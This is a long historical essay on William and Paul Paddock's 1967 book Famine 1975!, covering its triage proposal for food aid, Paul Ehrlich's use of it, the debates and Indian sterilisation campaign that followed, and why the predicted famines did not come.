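# Famine 1975! by William and Paul Paddock: a failed forecast and its use in arguments about AI catastrophe

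## What the Paddocks predicted and how they argued for it

*Famine 1975! America's Decision: Who Will Survive?* is a 1967 book by two American brothers, William and Paul Paddock. They predicted that famine would strike several poor countries by 1975, that it was too late to prevent it, and that the United States, unable to feed everyone, would have to choose which countries to feed. They would have refused food to India, among others. The book sold well. Like other neo-Malthusian writing of its time, it followed the English economist Thomas Malthus in arguing that population would outgrow the food supply unless people had fewer children. The mass famine the brothers predicted in India did not happen, and people who doubt warnings of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) now point to failed forecasts like this one.

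William Paddock was a plant pathologist. According to the obituary notice *Paddock, William 1921-2008*, he taught at Iowa State University in the 1950s and ran its research centre in Guatemala, where he developed a strain of corn that could survive tropical soils and resist disease. He also directed an agricultural school in Honduras. He believed that better plants could never feed a population that kept growing, that hopeful talk about poor countries feeding themselves was dangerous, and that government food aid, though well meant, had failed. Paul Paddock had spent his career abroad in the State Department's Foreign Service.

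When the brothers wrote, public health measures had cut death rates across the poor countries while birth rates stayed high. Tables in Archibald McPherson's *Action to Avert the Population-Food Crisis* (1969) put India's population at 523 million in 1968, growing by 2.5% a year, a rate that doubles a population in 28 years. Drought hit India in 1965 and again in 1966. *The Population Bomb* (1968), by the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich, cited United Nations figures showing that those two years had erased a decade of advances in food production in the developing nations.

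American grain made up much of the shortfall. TIME's *Foreign Relations* reported in 1965 that the United States had sold, bartered or given away $14 billion worth of surplus farm goods in eleven years under Public Law 480, the 1954 act behind the "Food for Peace" programme. India, the largest recipient, took 15% of the American wheat crop in 1964 and, by Ehrlich's figure, a quarter of it in 1966, some nine million tons.

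President Lyndon Johnson attached conditions to American food aid. His agriculture secretary, Orville Freeman, warned in 1965 that countries which neglected their farms for prestigious industrial projects could lose American food, a message that TIME took to be aimed at India. In 1966 Johnson asked Congress to back a "war against hunger" in which, as TIME quoted him, "the key to victory is selfhelp". The U.S. Information Agency's *Policy Program Directive* presented the new programme as an escape from the "frequently troublesome concept of surplus disposal". That same year Johnson refused to send India wheat until its government adopted a vigorous family planning programme. Historians still disagree about how far he believed India faced catastrophe and how far he needed the prospect of one to get food aid through Congress. The United States government was already using wheat to put pressure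 on other countries when the Paddocks published, and they proposed to go further by refusing some countries outright.

### From growing populations to a shortage of wheat

The opening chapter, "The Population-Food Collision Is Inevitable; It Is Foredoomed", contains the book's best-known image, which McPherson quotes in full. A locomotive is running at full throttle towards a mudslide that has covered the track just around the bend. The locomotive is the population explosion, and the mudslide is the poor countries' stagnant food production. Someone could have stopped the train miles back or shored up the hill years ago, but now it is too late.

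Like the image, the Paddocks' argument is about timing. S. D. S. (1968), reviewing the book for a British socialist magazine in *Book Review: Threat of Famine*, reports that they accepted that farmers could grow much more food and that birth rates could fall a long way, as Japan's had. But they denied that any of this could happen before the collision.

The statistician Bruce Trumbo summarised the Paddocks' reasoning in *A Matter of Fertility* (1969). The poor countries have exploding populations and static agriculture, so by 1975 several of them will be in a food crisis. They will not be able to pay for all the food they must import, so they will need charity. Wheat is the only food that matters for famine relief, and only the United States, Canada, Australia and Argentina grow it in significant amounts. Of these, only the United States has a history of giving wheat away, which makes it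 the "sole hope of the hungry nations". But even if Americans farm all their land, they cannot keep all the starving alive, so they must decide who gets the food.

Nearly all of the argument depends on harvests in the poor countries being "static". If harvests stay level while populations double in 28 years, food shortages follow almost by arithmetic. The later steps are claims about politics and are less certain. Ehrlich argued that Canada, Australia and Argentina would not give food away because they needed the money and would sell to hungry countries that could pay. Trumbo doubted that they could resist the pressure of an approaching world famine. The brothers themselves noticed that the limit on American food aid was not quite fixed either. A pound of grain-fed meat takes four to twelve pounds of feed grain, and they expected that Americans would have to eat less meat just to keep food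 aid at its existing level.

The Paddocks took the population half of their argument far enough to approve of a ruler who, they wrote, let people in his capital drink from puddles in the street although he could afford a clean water supply. He explained that he had seen Indian cities get pure water, and that he would build his own system once India had learned to feed the people the water kept alive. The Paddocks credited his reluctance over public health with limiting population growth and keeping the country relatively prosperous.

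### Why they expected no rescue

Trumbo reduces the case to two assumptions: that the poor countries could not curb their population growth, and that science could not find new sources of food in time. The brothers considered synthetic foods, crops grown without soil, desalted seawater, food from the oceans, better farming and contraception in turn. They called these "panaceas" and asserted that none would come soon enough. They also shrewdly remarked that scientists who kept promising a solution usually expected it to come from someone else's field.

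The Paddocks' view of contraception was close to the general opinion. Nearly half the people in the poor countries were under fifteen and would soon be having children of their own, so the population would keep rising for years even if each couple had a smaller family. McPherson, who was more hopeful than the Paddocks about food, thought that checking population growth would take until 1985 at the earliest and perhaps until 2000.

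The Paddocks based their case against novel foods on experience in Central America. A regional nutrition institute there had developed Incaparina, a cheap mixture of corn and cottonseed meal enriched with vitamins, to supply the protein missing from poor people's diets. Ehrlich quotes the brothers as writing that its effect "remains insignificant" after more than a decade on sale and a great deal of publicity. They blamed its bland taste and texture, and added that people's tastes in food are about as hard to change as their views on family planning. McPherson judged Incaparina a success against malnutrition in children, but conceded that output of such foods was still small compared with the need. The Paddocks' scepticism about new foods was reasonable as a forecast for the next eight years.

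The Paddocks knew that plant breeders in Mexico, including the American Norman Borlaug, had developed wheats that promised much larger harvests in the short term. *On the Survival of People and Nations* (Partridge, 1980) quotes a passage on Pakistan in which they say that officials who had obstructed Borlaug and his colleagues "have been converted or transferred". They thought minor bureaucrats would put up further roadblocks, "but the overall progress is assured". They expected the new wheats to succeed in Pakistan but still judged that the wheats would not save neighbouring India.

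William explained his doubts about India in a separate text, which Ehrlich also quotes. He understood why a country on the brink of famine would rush to plant Mexican wheat, but the testing had been limited, and "one wonders what unknown pathogens await a climatic change". This was a reasonable worry for a crop-disease specialist, since a single variety sown over a vast area can fail all at once. But it concerned what might go wrong later, and was no reason to think that Indian harvests would stay flat until 1975, as the forecast required.

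### Where the year 1975 came from

The surviving account of how the Paddocks arrived at 1975 is second-hand. It comes from an article on world food published in *Science* in August 1973 and read from on a radio programme the following month. LLILAS Benson (1973), a Latin American collection at the University of Texas, holds the programme's transcript. According to the article, the US Department of Agriculture projected in the mid-1960s that by 1984 poor countries would need more free or cheap food than the United States had to give. The Paddocks took the department's figures, assumed slightly faster population growth, and arrived at 1975.

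Other sources support parts of this account. Freeman, who ran the department, said in 1965 that the whole Western world would be unable to fill the gap "within 20 years", which fits a projection of 1984. S. D. S. describes 1975 as the year from which America could no longer supply the hungry nations on top of its domestic and commercial needs, so the Paddocks and the department were giving dates for the same event. Only the *Science* article gives faster population growth as the reason for the earlier date. Freeman warned that the shortage would come unless poor countries put more effort into farming, but the Paddocks dropped that condition when they brought the date forward by nine years.

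A small change in an assumption can move such a date by years. Suppose that a hypothetical country needs 100 units of food this year and grows 90, and that exporters can spare 30. If need grows at a yearly rate *n* and local output at a yearly rate *g*, the gap after *t* years is 100 × (1 + *n*)^*t* − 90 × (1 + *g*)^*t*. Famine threatens once the gap passes 30.

| Growth of need | Growth of local output | What happens |
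|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year | 2% a year | The gap passes 30 in year 20 |
| 3% a year | 2% a year | The gap passes 30 in year 13 |
| 2.5% a year | 2.5% a year | The gap passes 30 in year 45 |
| 2.5% a year | 3% a year | The gap closes in about year 22 |

The crisis comes seven years sooner if need grows half a percentage point faster. Adding half a point to output growth delays it by 25 years, and adding another half point prevents it. Raising output growth from half a point below the growth in need to half a point above it changes the outcome from famine to self-sufficiency. If the 30 units that exporters can spare grow by 1% a year, the crisis in the top row moves from year 20 to year 26.

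The example also gives some reason to question the word "slightly". The Paddocks halved the time remaining after 1966, from eighteen years to nine. Halving the wait in the top row would require need to grow by about 3.4% a year instead of 2.5%, which is more than a slight change. The department's real figures may have been more sensitive than these invented ones, or the Paddocks may have changed more than the population rate.

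Actual growth rates in the 1960s fell within this sensitive range. In McPherson's table, the population of the developing regions rises by a third between 1968 and 1980, or about 2.4% a year. Their agricultural production grew by 2.8% a year from 1962 to 1970, according to the *Science* article, then by 2% in 1971 and 1% in 1972. Farm output in the poor countries was growing at roughly the same rate as population, a little faster in good years and slower in bad ones, and nobody in 1967 could have derived a firm date for famine from such numbers. The brothers did not always defer to statistics anyway. Trumbo quotes a passage in which one of them recalls a professor's advice to discard statistics that contradict reasoned judgment, and says he has often benefited from it.

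William did not stick to 1975 for long. In January 1970 he told a Rotary Club that famines were "absolutely inevitable" but would come "sooner or later", according to The Milwaukee Journal's *World Faces Big Famine, Expert Says* (1970). The new edition of the book, Paddock and Paddock's *Time of Famines* (1976), dropped the date from its title. A prediction of famine "sooner or later" is much harder to disprove than one of famine by 1975, but it is also much less useful to a government deciding where to send its wheat.

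### The triage of nations

The brothers took their answer to the shortage from military medicine. When a battle leaves more wounded than the field hospital's doctors can treat, the staff practise triage. They sort the men into those who will die regardless, those who will live without treatment, and those whom prompt treatment can save, and they treat only the last group. A doctor who spends an hour on a dying man lets another die who might have lived. Borrowing Johnson's phrase, the Paddocks wrote that in the coming war against hunger, the leadership in Washington was the medical staff and the hungry nations were the wounded.

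The book briefly describes the farming, politics and population of seven countries so that readers can vote on each themselves before turning to the brothers' answers a few pages later.

| Verdict | Countries | Food aid |
|---|---|---|
| "Can't be saved" | India, Egypt, Haiti | None |
| "Walking wounded" | Libya, The Gambia | None; they will suffer but pull through |
| "Should receive food" | Pakistan, Tunisia | All that the United States can spare |

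The Paddocks considered a country hopeless if its population growth had already passed what its land could yield and "inadequate leadership and other divisive factors" made disaster certain. In their view, sending food to such a country was "to throw sand in the ocean". According to Trumbo, they also listed six further considerations, some that the US government should weigh, such as a country's military value to the United States, and some that it should ignore, such as the risk of a communist takeover.

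Ehrlich, who endorsed the plan, reported the reasoning for three of the verdicts. Libya had oil and could buy its food. Pakistan, or at least its western half, had a tough-minded president in Ayub Khan, and American grain might give the government time to press ahead with birth control and better farming. India was so far behind that no amount of food aid could sustain it until it became self-sufficient. Ehrlich qualified the claims about Libya and India with "probably" and the one about Pakistan with "may".

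The Paddocks were judging governments as much as harvests. In the passage on Egypt that Partridge quotes, they complain at length that President Nasser worked against American policy in the Middle East and the Congo, which had no bearing on whether Egyptians could grow enough to eat. Their favorable rating of Pakistan depended heavily on who was in power there.

India mattered most because of its size. It had taken a quarter of the American wheat crop in 1966, and if grain was as scarce as the Paddocks believed, cutting India off would free more for other countries than any other decision Washington could make. But if there was no shortage, it would withhold food from some 500 million people and save nobody. The Paddocks had no doubt about the shortage. In the title of their last chapter, they called the coming famines a possible "Catalyst for a Period of American Greatness".

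## How the forecast was received and what Ehrlich made of it

Few specialists were as certain of the shortage as the Paddocks. Many people in the late 1960s feared hunger in the poor countries, and doubts about India were respectable. But many who warned of hunger thought governments could still prevent mass famine, and the US Department of Agriculture expected the world to have surplus grain.

### What other forecasters expected

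In his 1969 survey, McPherson compared three recent books. He put *Famine 1975!* at the pessimistic extreme, *World Without Hunger* (1968), by Agriculture Secretary Orville Freeman, at the optimistic extreme, and *No Easy Harvest* (1967) between them. Max Millikan and David Hapgood drew *No Easy Harvest* largely from a six-week conference of 44 specialists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They thought that a decent food supply would take a gigantic effort and painful social change. Even Freeman gave the world fifteen to twenty years at most to bring food and population into balance, and he did not predict that it would succeed.

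McPherson thought most writers on the subject would agree that an early and massive effort could avert widespread famine. They disagreed about whether anyone would make the effort. The Paddocks were an exception because they believed it was already too late. McPherson chose the three books to show how far opinion diverged, so we cannot infer from his survey how many experts held each view.

In June 1967 a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee warned of the "grim reality" of a food shortage over the following two decades, in a passage quoted by Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future. The panel expected family planning to work too slowly to prevent the shortage. Its claim was still weaker than that of Famine 1975!, which predicted mass famine within eight years.

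The Paddocks' pessimism about India was more widely shared. In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich quoted Raymond Ewell, who knew the country well and did not see how it could feed another 200 million people by 1980, although he thought it might by 1990. The forecaster Louis Bean put the odds at two to one that Indian grain harvests would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years, too little for a growing population. When an Indian diplomat hoped for self-sufficiency in food by 1971, Ehrlich replied that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who believed it would happen.

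The best evidence against the Paddocks came from the Department of Agriculture, whose earlier projections they had reportedly used. Martin Abel and Anthony Rojko (1967), in *World Food Situation, Prospects for World Grain Production, Consumption, and Trade*, projected the world's grain supply and demand to 1980. They chose grain because most food comes from it, directly or through livestock. They started from the production trends of 1954 to 1966, adjusted them for recent policy changes, and estimated how much grain people would consume as populations and incomes grew. They assumed that prices would stay near their recent average and that American farmers would harvest 186 million acres of grain, compared with about 165 million in 1967. They tried four rates of progress for the poor countries.

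| Grain output in poor importing countries during the 1970s | Their import needs in 1980 (million tons) | India's part of those imports | Spare world capacity in 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5% a year, as before | 58.5 | 20.0 | 30.1 |
| Grows 2.5% a year, after faster progress in India and Pakistan in the late 1960s | 54.3 | 16.5 | 34.3 |
| Grows 2.9% a year | about 52 | 10.3 | 38.9 |
| Growth speeds up to 4% a year by 1975 | about 29 | 1.1 | 62.8 |

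Even in the top row, where the poor countries do no better than before, the world can grow 30 million tons more than it uses. Grain output in these countries had been growing by 2.5% a year, about as fast as their populations, though the Paddocks had called agriculture there static. The Paddocks had also written that the United States could not keep all the starving alive even if it farmed all its land. Abel and Rojko, by contrast, thought that about 165 million American acres would be enough to balance the world market, and that governments would have to restrain production to stop prices falling.

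The department had been much gloomier a few years before because some of its earlier studies had set a nutritional target for the poor countries and compared the grain they would need with American production alone. Abel and Rojko noted that the same comparison would give a similar answer with their own data. Their result differed because they counted every country's harvest and estimated what people would actually consume as their incomes rose.

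Resources objected to the change from need to "effective demand", meaning what people can pay for. The President's advisers had already explained that an Indian who earns 28 cents a day can spend at most about 25 cents on food. A poor country's effective demand therefore stays low however hungry its people are, and by this measure no food gap can ever appear. The magazine also suspected a motive for the change. In 1966 Freeman had called it "morally unacceptable" that hungry countries might wait three decades for an adequate diet. Then a large American wheat crop lowered prices and angered farmers, and Freeman cut the acreage allotted to wheat for 1968 by 9 million acres in the same season that his department took a more relaxed view of world hunger.

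The objection is a good one, but it does not vindicate the Paddocks. Abel and Rojko acknowledged that average diets would still fall below minimum calorie standards in 1980 unless output growth reached 4%, which they thought very unlikely. In the table's second row, India falls short by 7 kilograms of grain per person a year, or about 5 million tons for nearly 700 million people, against 34 million tons of spare capacity. Feeding the poorest would have taken more than the average suggests, because food is never shared equally. Even so, triage makes sense only if there is too little grain for everyone, and these figures describe people too poor to buy grain that farmers elsewhere could easily have grown.

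Trumbo, the statistician, sharply criticized the Paddocks' evidence. He objected to a diagram that showed a steep rise in population beside a curve of food production per person, with a "gratuitous plunging projection" after 1965. Food per person already takes population into account, so the diagram counts population growth twice. He called the professor's advice to throw out unwelcome statistics "soundly based", apparently in irony, since he immediately complained that outrageous abuses of statistics were "all too frequent" in the early chapters. Yet in 1969 he still found the theme of impending disaster "plausible enough to deserve serious thought", because almost any data on food and population gave a disagreeable picture without manipulation.

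### What *The Population Bomb* took from the Paddocks

*The Population Bomb* opens by announcing that the battle to feed humanity is over. In the 1970s, Ehrlich wrote in the prologue, "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death", whatever crash programmes anyone started at that point. Later in the book he was less sure, and he treated as a planning assumption what the prologue had stated as a flat prediction. If the optimists were right, he wrote, the level of misery at the time would last perhaps another two decades, but if the pessimists were right, massive famines would come possibly in the early 1970s and certainly by the early 1980s. He thought most of the evidence so far favoured the pessimists and that "we should plan on the assumption that they are correct".

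Ehrlich knew that some agriculturists, especially in the Department of Agriculture, had become more hopeful. He attributed their optimism largely to the good weather of 1967. He considered the new wheat and rice the most promising way to reduce the coming famines, but he thought it wiser to accept the pessimistic estimates until the new crops had been proven.

Ehrlich relied heavily on the Paddocks, but he also used other sources. He wrote that their book "may be remembered as one of the most important books of our age" and that there was "no rational choice" except to adopt some form of their strategy. He took triage entirely from them, including the conclusion that India should get no more food if they had classed it correctly. His notes cite their book for the claim that population growth overtook food production around 1958, and for the failure of novel foods. William's article on crop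 disease gave him a reason to distrust the new wheat. His harvest figures came from the United Nations, and he relied on Ewell and Bean for India's prospects. Ehrlich was an entomologist who studied butterflies and had made no food projections of his own, so his book and the Paddocks' do not count as two independent forecasts.

Much of what Ehrlich added was outside the food argument. He thought that pesticides, pollution and ruined soil might eventually kill more people than any food shortage. He wanted population control in the United States too, by compulsion if voluntary methods failed. He proposed that the rich countries "rehabilitate" selected areas with farming aid, industry and birth control, while controlling migration so that people from less fortunate places could not swamp them. The Paddocks had judged whole countries, but Ehrlich judged areas within them, so parts of India might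 get help and others not, and West Pakistan might receive aid but not East Pakistan. He suggested that the United States should perhaps support secession where the seceding region was the more developed one.

Ehrlich also went beyond triage and supported coercion. The Indian minister Sripati Chandrasekhar had suggested sterilising every Indian man with three or more children. Ehrlich wrote that the United States should have pressed India to go ahead and offered helicopters, surgical instruments and doctors to train staff to perform vasectomies. He defended this by writing, "Coercion? Perhaps, but coercion in a good cause."

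In a short last chapter, Ehrlich asked what would follow if he was wrong. He borrowed the form of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safe bet because a believer loses nothing if there is no God. Ehrlich argued that his programme would save the world if he was right, and that if he was wrong, people would still be "better fed, better housed, and happier, thanks to our efforts". This leaves out the people a false alarm would have seriously harmed, including the Indians who would have lost their food aid and the men who would have undergone vasectomies under pressure.

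Ehrlich's book brought these ideas to far more people than the Paddocks had reached. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, Ehrlich and his wife Anne wrote the first draft in about three weeks from his lecture notes, and no major newspaper reviewed it for four months. Then in February 1970 he appeared on the *Tonight Show*, where he was funny and blunt, and the book climbed the best-seller lists and eventually sold millions of copies. Ehrlich later complained to the magazine that people quoted his "scenarios" as predictions. The book labels its imagined futures as possibilities, but the prologue has no such label. In 1970 he also told CBS News that "the end" would come within fifteen years.

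### Triage and the lifeboat

The idea of triage returned when food prices rose sharply. World food production fell in 1972 for the first time in twenty years, the Soviet Union bought 28 million tons of wheat, and by early 1975 wheat prices had doubled and rice prices had tripled. Bangladesh, formerly East Pakistan, could not pay for the grain it needed. NZPA-Reuter's *'Leave poorest to starve' argued* (1975) described a growing debate in American universities and government over whether to give up on the poorest countries. An unnamed advocate said that sending them aid was "like throwing sand in the sea". The Paddocks had used almost the same phrase eight years earlier.

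The biologist Garrett Hardin of the University of California compared each rich nation to a lifeboat with the world's poor swimming around it. If the passengers take everyone aboard, the boat sinks and everyone drowns. The press often conflated this argument with triage, but the case for triage depends on a shortage of food. Hardin argued that aid does harm even when there is enough food, because the people it saves have children and more people will starve later.

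India's ambassador in Washington, T. N. Kaul, called triage and the lifeboat "pernicious, inhuman doctrines". Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, pointed out that nations, unlike wounded soldiers, do not die: "You can't bury them. They're there." He also said the lifeboat was not full, since the countries in need could still grow more food.

The historian Geoffrey Barraclough was the angriest. In an essay for The New York Review of Books, he attacked a "vociferous lunatic fringe" led by Jay Forrester, an MIT professor who wanted aid to go to the countries most likely to survive. Barraclough compared the proposal to the Nazi Final Solution. His better argument was that hunger came from unequal distribution. American livestock ate some 140 million tons of grain a year, more than twice the world's cereal shortfall in 1972–73, and until 1974 the American government had been paying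 farmers to leave about 50 million acres unplanted. He was not an optimist himself, and in the same essay he expected the world's oil to run out within about fifty years.

Of the four, Alan Berg (1975) answered Hardin most directly, in *Fear of Trying*, a draft in the World Bank's archives. He first argued that the emergency was smaller than claimed. About ten million Africans had been at risk of starvation, equal to a sixth of the population of the Indian state of Bihar. India had raised its grain output from 72 million tons in 1966 to about 108 million five years later, and by 1975 a few per cent either way made the difference between a good year and a bad one. If the four largest wheat exporters had kept planting as much as in 1968, they would have grown 90 million tons more over the next four years. Berg thought Hardin's lifeboat had room for many more people.

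Berg also disputed Hardin's claim that food aid only breeds more hungry people. He argued that parents who expect to lose half their children need eight births to be sure of two surviving sons. In the Indian state of Kerala, which had good nutrition and the country's lowest infant mortality, the birth rate had fallen from 37 to 27 per thousand in ten years, although its people were no richer than other Indians. Keeping children alive might therefore slow population growth. One state is weak evidence, and Kerala's high literacy may explain part of the fall, but Hardin's argument holds only if keeping children alive speeds up population growth. Berg still expected massive increases in malnutrition and thought the situation might become desperate if birth rates stayed high. He also feared that predictions of doom would discourage people from acting and so help make the predictions come true.

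### What governments did

Triage was still a proposal in 1975, and the United States never adopted it as a rule for food aid. Ehrlich reported that the idea alarmed the Indian government, which feared losing its American grain. But the US government went on choosing recipients mainly for other reasons. In the year before Berg wrote, 70% of its cheap food sales went to what it called security countries, chiefly Vietnam and Cambodia. The Paddocks had wanted officials to consider a country's military value, so they might have approved of part of this, but nobody was choosing countries by whether food could save them. Congress moved to favor the neediest countries. In December 1974 it amended the foreign aid law to limit the share for countries outside the United Nations' list of the neediest to 30%.

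India's sterilisation campaign has a different history. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in June 1975 and suspended democratic government, and her son Sanjay drove a programme to cut births. Breakthrough Journal's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* describes how local officials, with quotas to meet, rounded men up or denied them food rations and housing permits until they agreed to an operation. Hundreds of men died, possibly thousands. The journal gives a figure of over six million sterilisations in 1976, while Smithsonian magazine gives more than eight million for 1975. Smithsonian's date is probably wrong, since the emergency began only in mid-1975 and the figure fits India's financial year from April 1976 to March 1977 much better.

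Breakthrough Journal traces the campaign to the fear Ehrlich spread and to the Western policymakers and philanthropists who acted on it. Ehrlich did argue for American pressure of this kind, and to a very large audience, but the movement was older than his book. The businessman Hugh Moore had been distributing a pamphlet called *The Population Bomb* since 1954, and Ehrlich borrowed its title. President Johnson had made family planning a condition of wheat for India in 1966. The Ford Foundation had worked on Indian family planning before Ehrlich was famous, and the proposal to sterilise fathers of three came from Chandrasekhar. Sanjay Gandhi had his own reasons, including pressure on land, jobs and housing.

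The Paddocks played an even smaller part in this. They proposed withholding food, and neither account of the campaign mentions them. McNamara rejected triage and called the lifeboat comparison "morally repulsive", but he welcomed the Indian programme, saying India was moving "at long last" to deal with its population problem. Ehrlich had supported sterilisation and foreign pressure, but he denied responsibility for the abuses. He said he had not supported the brutality, though it is hard to see how anyone could have sterilised every Indian father of three without brutality.

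### The dispute over Ehrlich's record

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93. His university's notice, *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, 2026), called him a giant of evolutionary and population biology. Kovarik's *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* (2026) portrayed him as believing that scientists had a duty to speak out. The Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn't* (2026) opened by calling him a crank and a false prophet. *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) credited him with pioneering the study of co-evolution, the way species shape one another's evolution, but said his overemphasis on population had influenced oppressive policies.

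His defenders also argued that he had been broadly right. In MAHB's *Tributes to Paul R. Ehrlich* (2026), the campaign group Sustainable Population Australia wrote that the addition of five billion people to the world's population since 1968 showed the "general thrust" of his work to be correct. That claim is much safer than Ehrlich's own because it gives no date. He had predicted hundreds of millions of deaths from starvation in a particular decade, and they did not happen. The population growth also fits poorly with his forecast, since he had expected famine to raise the world's death rate.

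The argument resumed in November, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute to Ehrlich. Bolt (2026), in *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring*, told conservative readers about it on 1 December. Two days later Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objected that the journal had called him a "visionary" without explaining that his vision included helicopters and surgical instruments for a coercive sterilisation campaign in India. She thought this deserved a paragraph "alongside the butterflies he studied".

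Demsas describes the book fairly on India, except that Chandrasekhar, not Ehrlich, decided how many children were enough. Her title goes too far, since even critical obituaries credit Ehrlich's work on co-evolution. Her subtitle, which asks how many billions of people a man must "wish dead" before it comes up in his eulogy, is unfair because Ehrlich wanted fewer births and wrote about famine as a horror to prevent. But he also endorsed a plan that could have ended food aid to India when he believed mass starvation was coming.

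## Why the predicted famines did not come

India had no mass famine in the 1970s. The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2025) lists famines since 1870 that killed at least 100,000 people. Its last Indian entry is the Bengal famine of 1942–44, and it has no entries for Egypt or Haiti, the other two countries the Paddocks thought nobody could save. An older list from Our World in Data (2017) includes famines with as few as 1,000 deaths. For these three countries, it adds only one case after 1967, a drought in the Indian state of Maharashtra in 1972–73, and scholars disagree about whether many people died in it.

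The brothers' forecast that American food aid would fall short from 1975 was more accurate. The magazine Sojourners put American food aid for the 1975 fiscal year at a little over 4 million tons for the whole world, less than half of what India alone had received in 1966. But the United States had not run out of grain. It had sold much of its grain and had kept farmland idle until 1974.

The claim that other exporters would give no significant help was too strong. Under the Food Aid Convention of 1967, Canada and Australia promised to give grain every year, though far less than the United States. No one knows whether they would have fed India through a mass famine, because the need never arose.

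The table below shows how many people died in great famines in each decade. It uses the World Peace Foundation's list and spreads each famine's deaths evenly over its years.

| Decade | Deaths in great famines | Deadliest cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | About 22 million in China, 0.9 million elsewhere | China, Biafra (Nigeria) |
| 1970s | 3.8 million | Bangladesh, Cambodia |
| 1980s | 1.6 million | Ethiopia |
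| 1990s | 0.9 million | North Korea |

Nearly all the famine deaths counted for the 1960s come from the famine of Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, which ended five years before the Paddocks' book appeared. The decade's total therefore gives the false impression that famine deaths fell sharply just after they wrote. Estimates of the deaths in China run from 15 million to 36 million. The Chinese authorities denied that there had been a famine, and researchers could not work out its scale until the government released population data in the early 1980s. When the Paddocks warned about famine in India, they could not have known how many people had just starved in neighboring China.

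Excluding China, famines were about four times as deadly in the 1970s as in the 1960s. Roughly 1.8 million of the deaths were in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, where drought or floods struck very poor people. These cases come closest to what the Paddocks described. Most of the other deaths occurred in wars or under the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. The African figures are rough because the methods behind them were often no better than those of a century earlier, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025). But no plausible correction would bring the decade's total near Ehrlich's "hundreds of millions", which is more than fifty times as large.

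### Dwarf wheat, fertiliser and guaranteed prices

The most familiar explanation is that the Green Revolution prevented the famines. Nitrogen fertiliser increased wheat yields, but too much of it made the ears of the tall traditional varieties so heavy that the stalks fell over before the harvest. Borlaug crossed Mexican wheats with short Japanese ones. The new plants had short, stiff stalks that could hold up a heavy ear, and they put more of their growth into grain instead of straw. Farmers could now use more fertiliser and got more grain from each kilogram. According to Butterflies and Wheels' *Green Myth vs. the Green Revolution*, a kilogram of nitrogen added ten kilograms of grain with the old varieties and 20 to 25 with the new ones.

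The new wheat needed reliable water, so it did best where farmers had irrigation, above all in Punjab and Haryana. Farmers also had to pay for seed and fertiliser months before selling the crop. The Indian government took on part of that risk by subsidising fertiliser and irrigation, giving farmers credit and guaranteeing a minimum price for their grain, as Breakthrough Journal describes. The state-owned Food Corporation of India bought the grain and kept reserves, and a public distribution system sold it cheaply to the poor.

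This work had begun before the Paddocks published. The Indian plant breeder M. S. Swaminathan obtained money for demonstration plots in 1964, according to Hansch's *India’s Conquest of Famine* (2026). Links' *The Green Revolution* reports that wheat yields per hectare in Punjab doubled between 1965–66 and 1970–71, though rice yields rose much less.

India's official harvest figures show the effect on the whole country. Grain here includes pulses such as lentils. The last column divides each harvest by the estimated population, assuming steady growth at the rate between the censuses of 1971 (548 million) and 1981 (683 million).

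| Crop year | Wheat (million tons) | All grain (million tons) | Grain per person (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–65 | 12.3 | 89.4 | 186 |
| 1965–66 (drought) | 10.4 | 72.4 | 147 |
| 1966–67 (drought) | 11.4 | 74.2 | 148 |
| 1967–68 | 16.5 | 95.1 | 185 |
| 1970–71 | 23.8 | 108.4 | 198 |
| 1972–73 (drought) | 24.7 | 97.0 | 169 |
| 1974–75 | 24.1 | 99.8 | 167 |
| 1975–76 | 28.8 | 121.0 | 198 |

The Paddocks were right that flat harvests would lead to disaster, but India's harvests grew. Between 1964–65 and 1970–71, wheat output almost doubled and supplied about 60% of the growth in all grain. If harvests had stayed at their 1964–65 level, as the Paddocks' "static" agriculture implied, India would have grown about 149 kilograms per person by 1975, as little as in the droughts. Returning to 186 kilograms would have taken some 22 million tons of imports a year, more than twice what the United States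 sent in 1966.

### The case that no famine was coming

Some revisionist scholars deny that the new wheat saved India, because they think India was never heading for mass famine. Stone (2023) argues in *The Green Revolution is a Warning, not a Blueprint* that India imported wheat in the 1960s because of its policies, not because it had too many people. In his account, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru put heavy industry first and accepted American surplus grain as cheap food for city workers. The government encouraged farmers to grow export crops instead of food, and they moved millions of acres from rice to jute. The drought then reduced the harvest, which recovered when the drought ended, as it normally would.

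Stone attributes the wheat boom that followed mostly to higher government prices. Farmers planted more wheat and less of other crops, so output of rice, maize and pulses grew more slowly. He argues that total grain output only returned to its old rate of growth. Fertiliser use rose from 8 kilograms per ton of food in 1965 to 44 kilograms in 1980. India had replaced nearly free wheat imports with fertiliser imports bought with scarce foreign currency.

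Grain output per person supports much of this. India grew 186 kilograms per person before the droughts and 185 kilograms just after them. Output reached 198 kilograms in the best years but fell below 170 in two bad ones. Wheat alone would suggest a far larger improvement.

Rainfall records also support Stone. In *Making Famine History* (2007), the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda lists twenty drought years for India as a whole between 1871 and 2002, with only one case of two in a row. He also notes that the worst famines have usually followed two consecutive failed harvests. The Paddocks wrote just after two such harvests in India, when it was easy to mistake a rare run of bad weather for a trend.

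But after the droughts, most of the growth in India's grain output had to come from higher yields. Farmers had increased the area under grain by about a fifth in the fifteen years before the droughts, and by less than a tenth over the next eleven. A better price might persuade a farmer to switch from chickpeas to wheat, but it would not have doubled Punjab's wheat yields without seed that could use the extra fertiliser. Stone shows that the Green Revolution added less to India's total food supply than the wheat boom suggests, but not that the food supply could have kept pace with the population without it.

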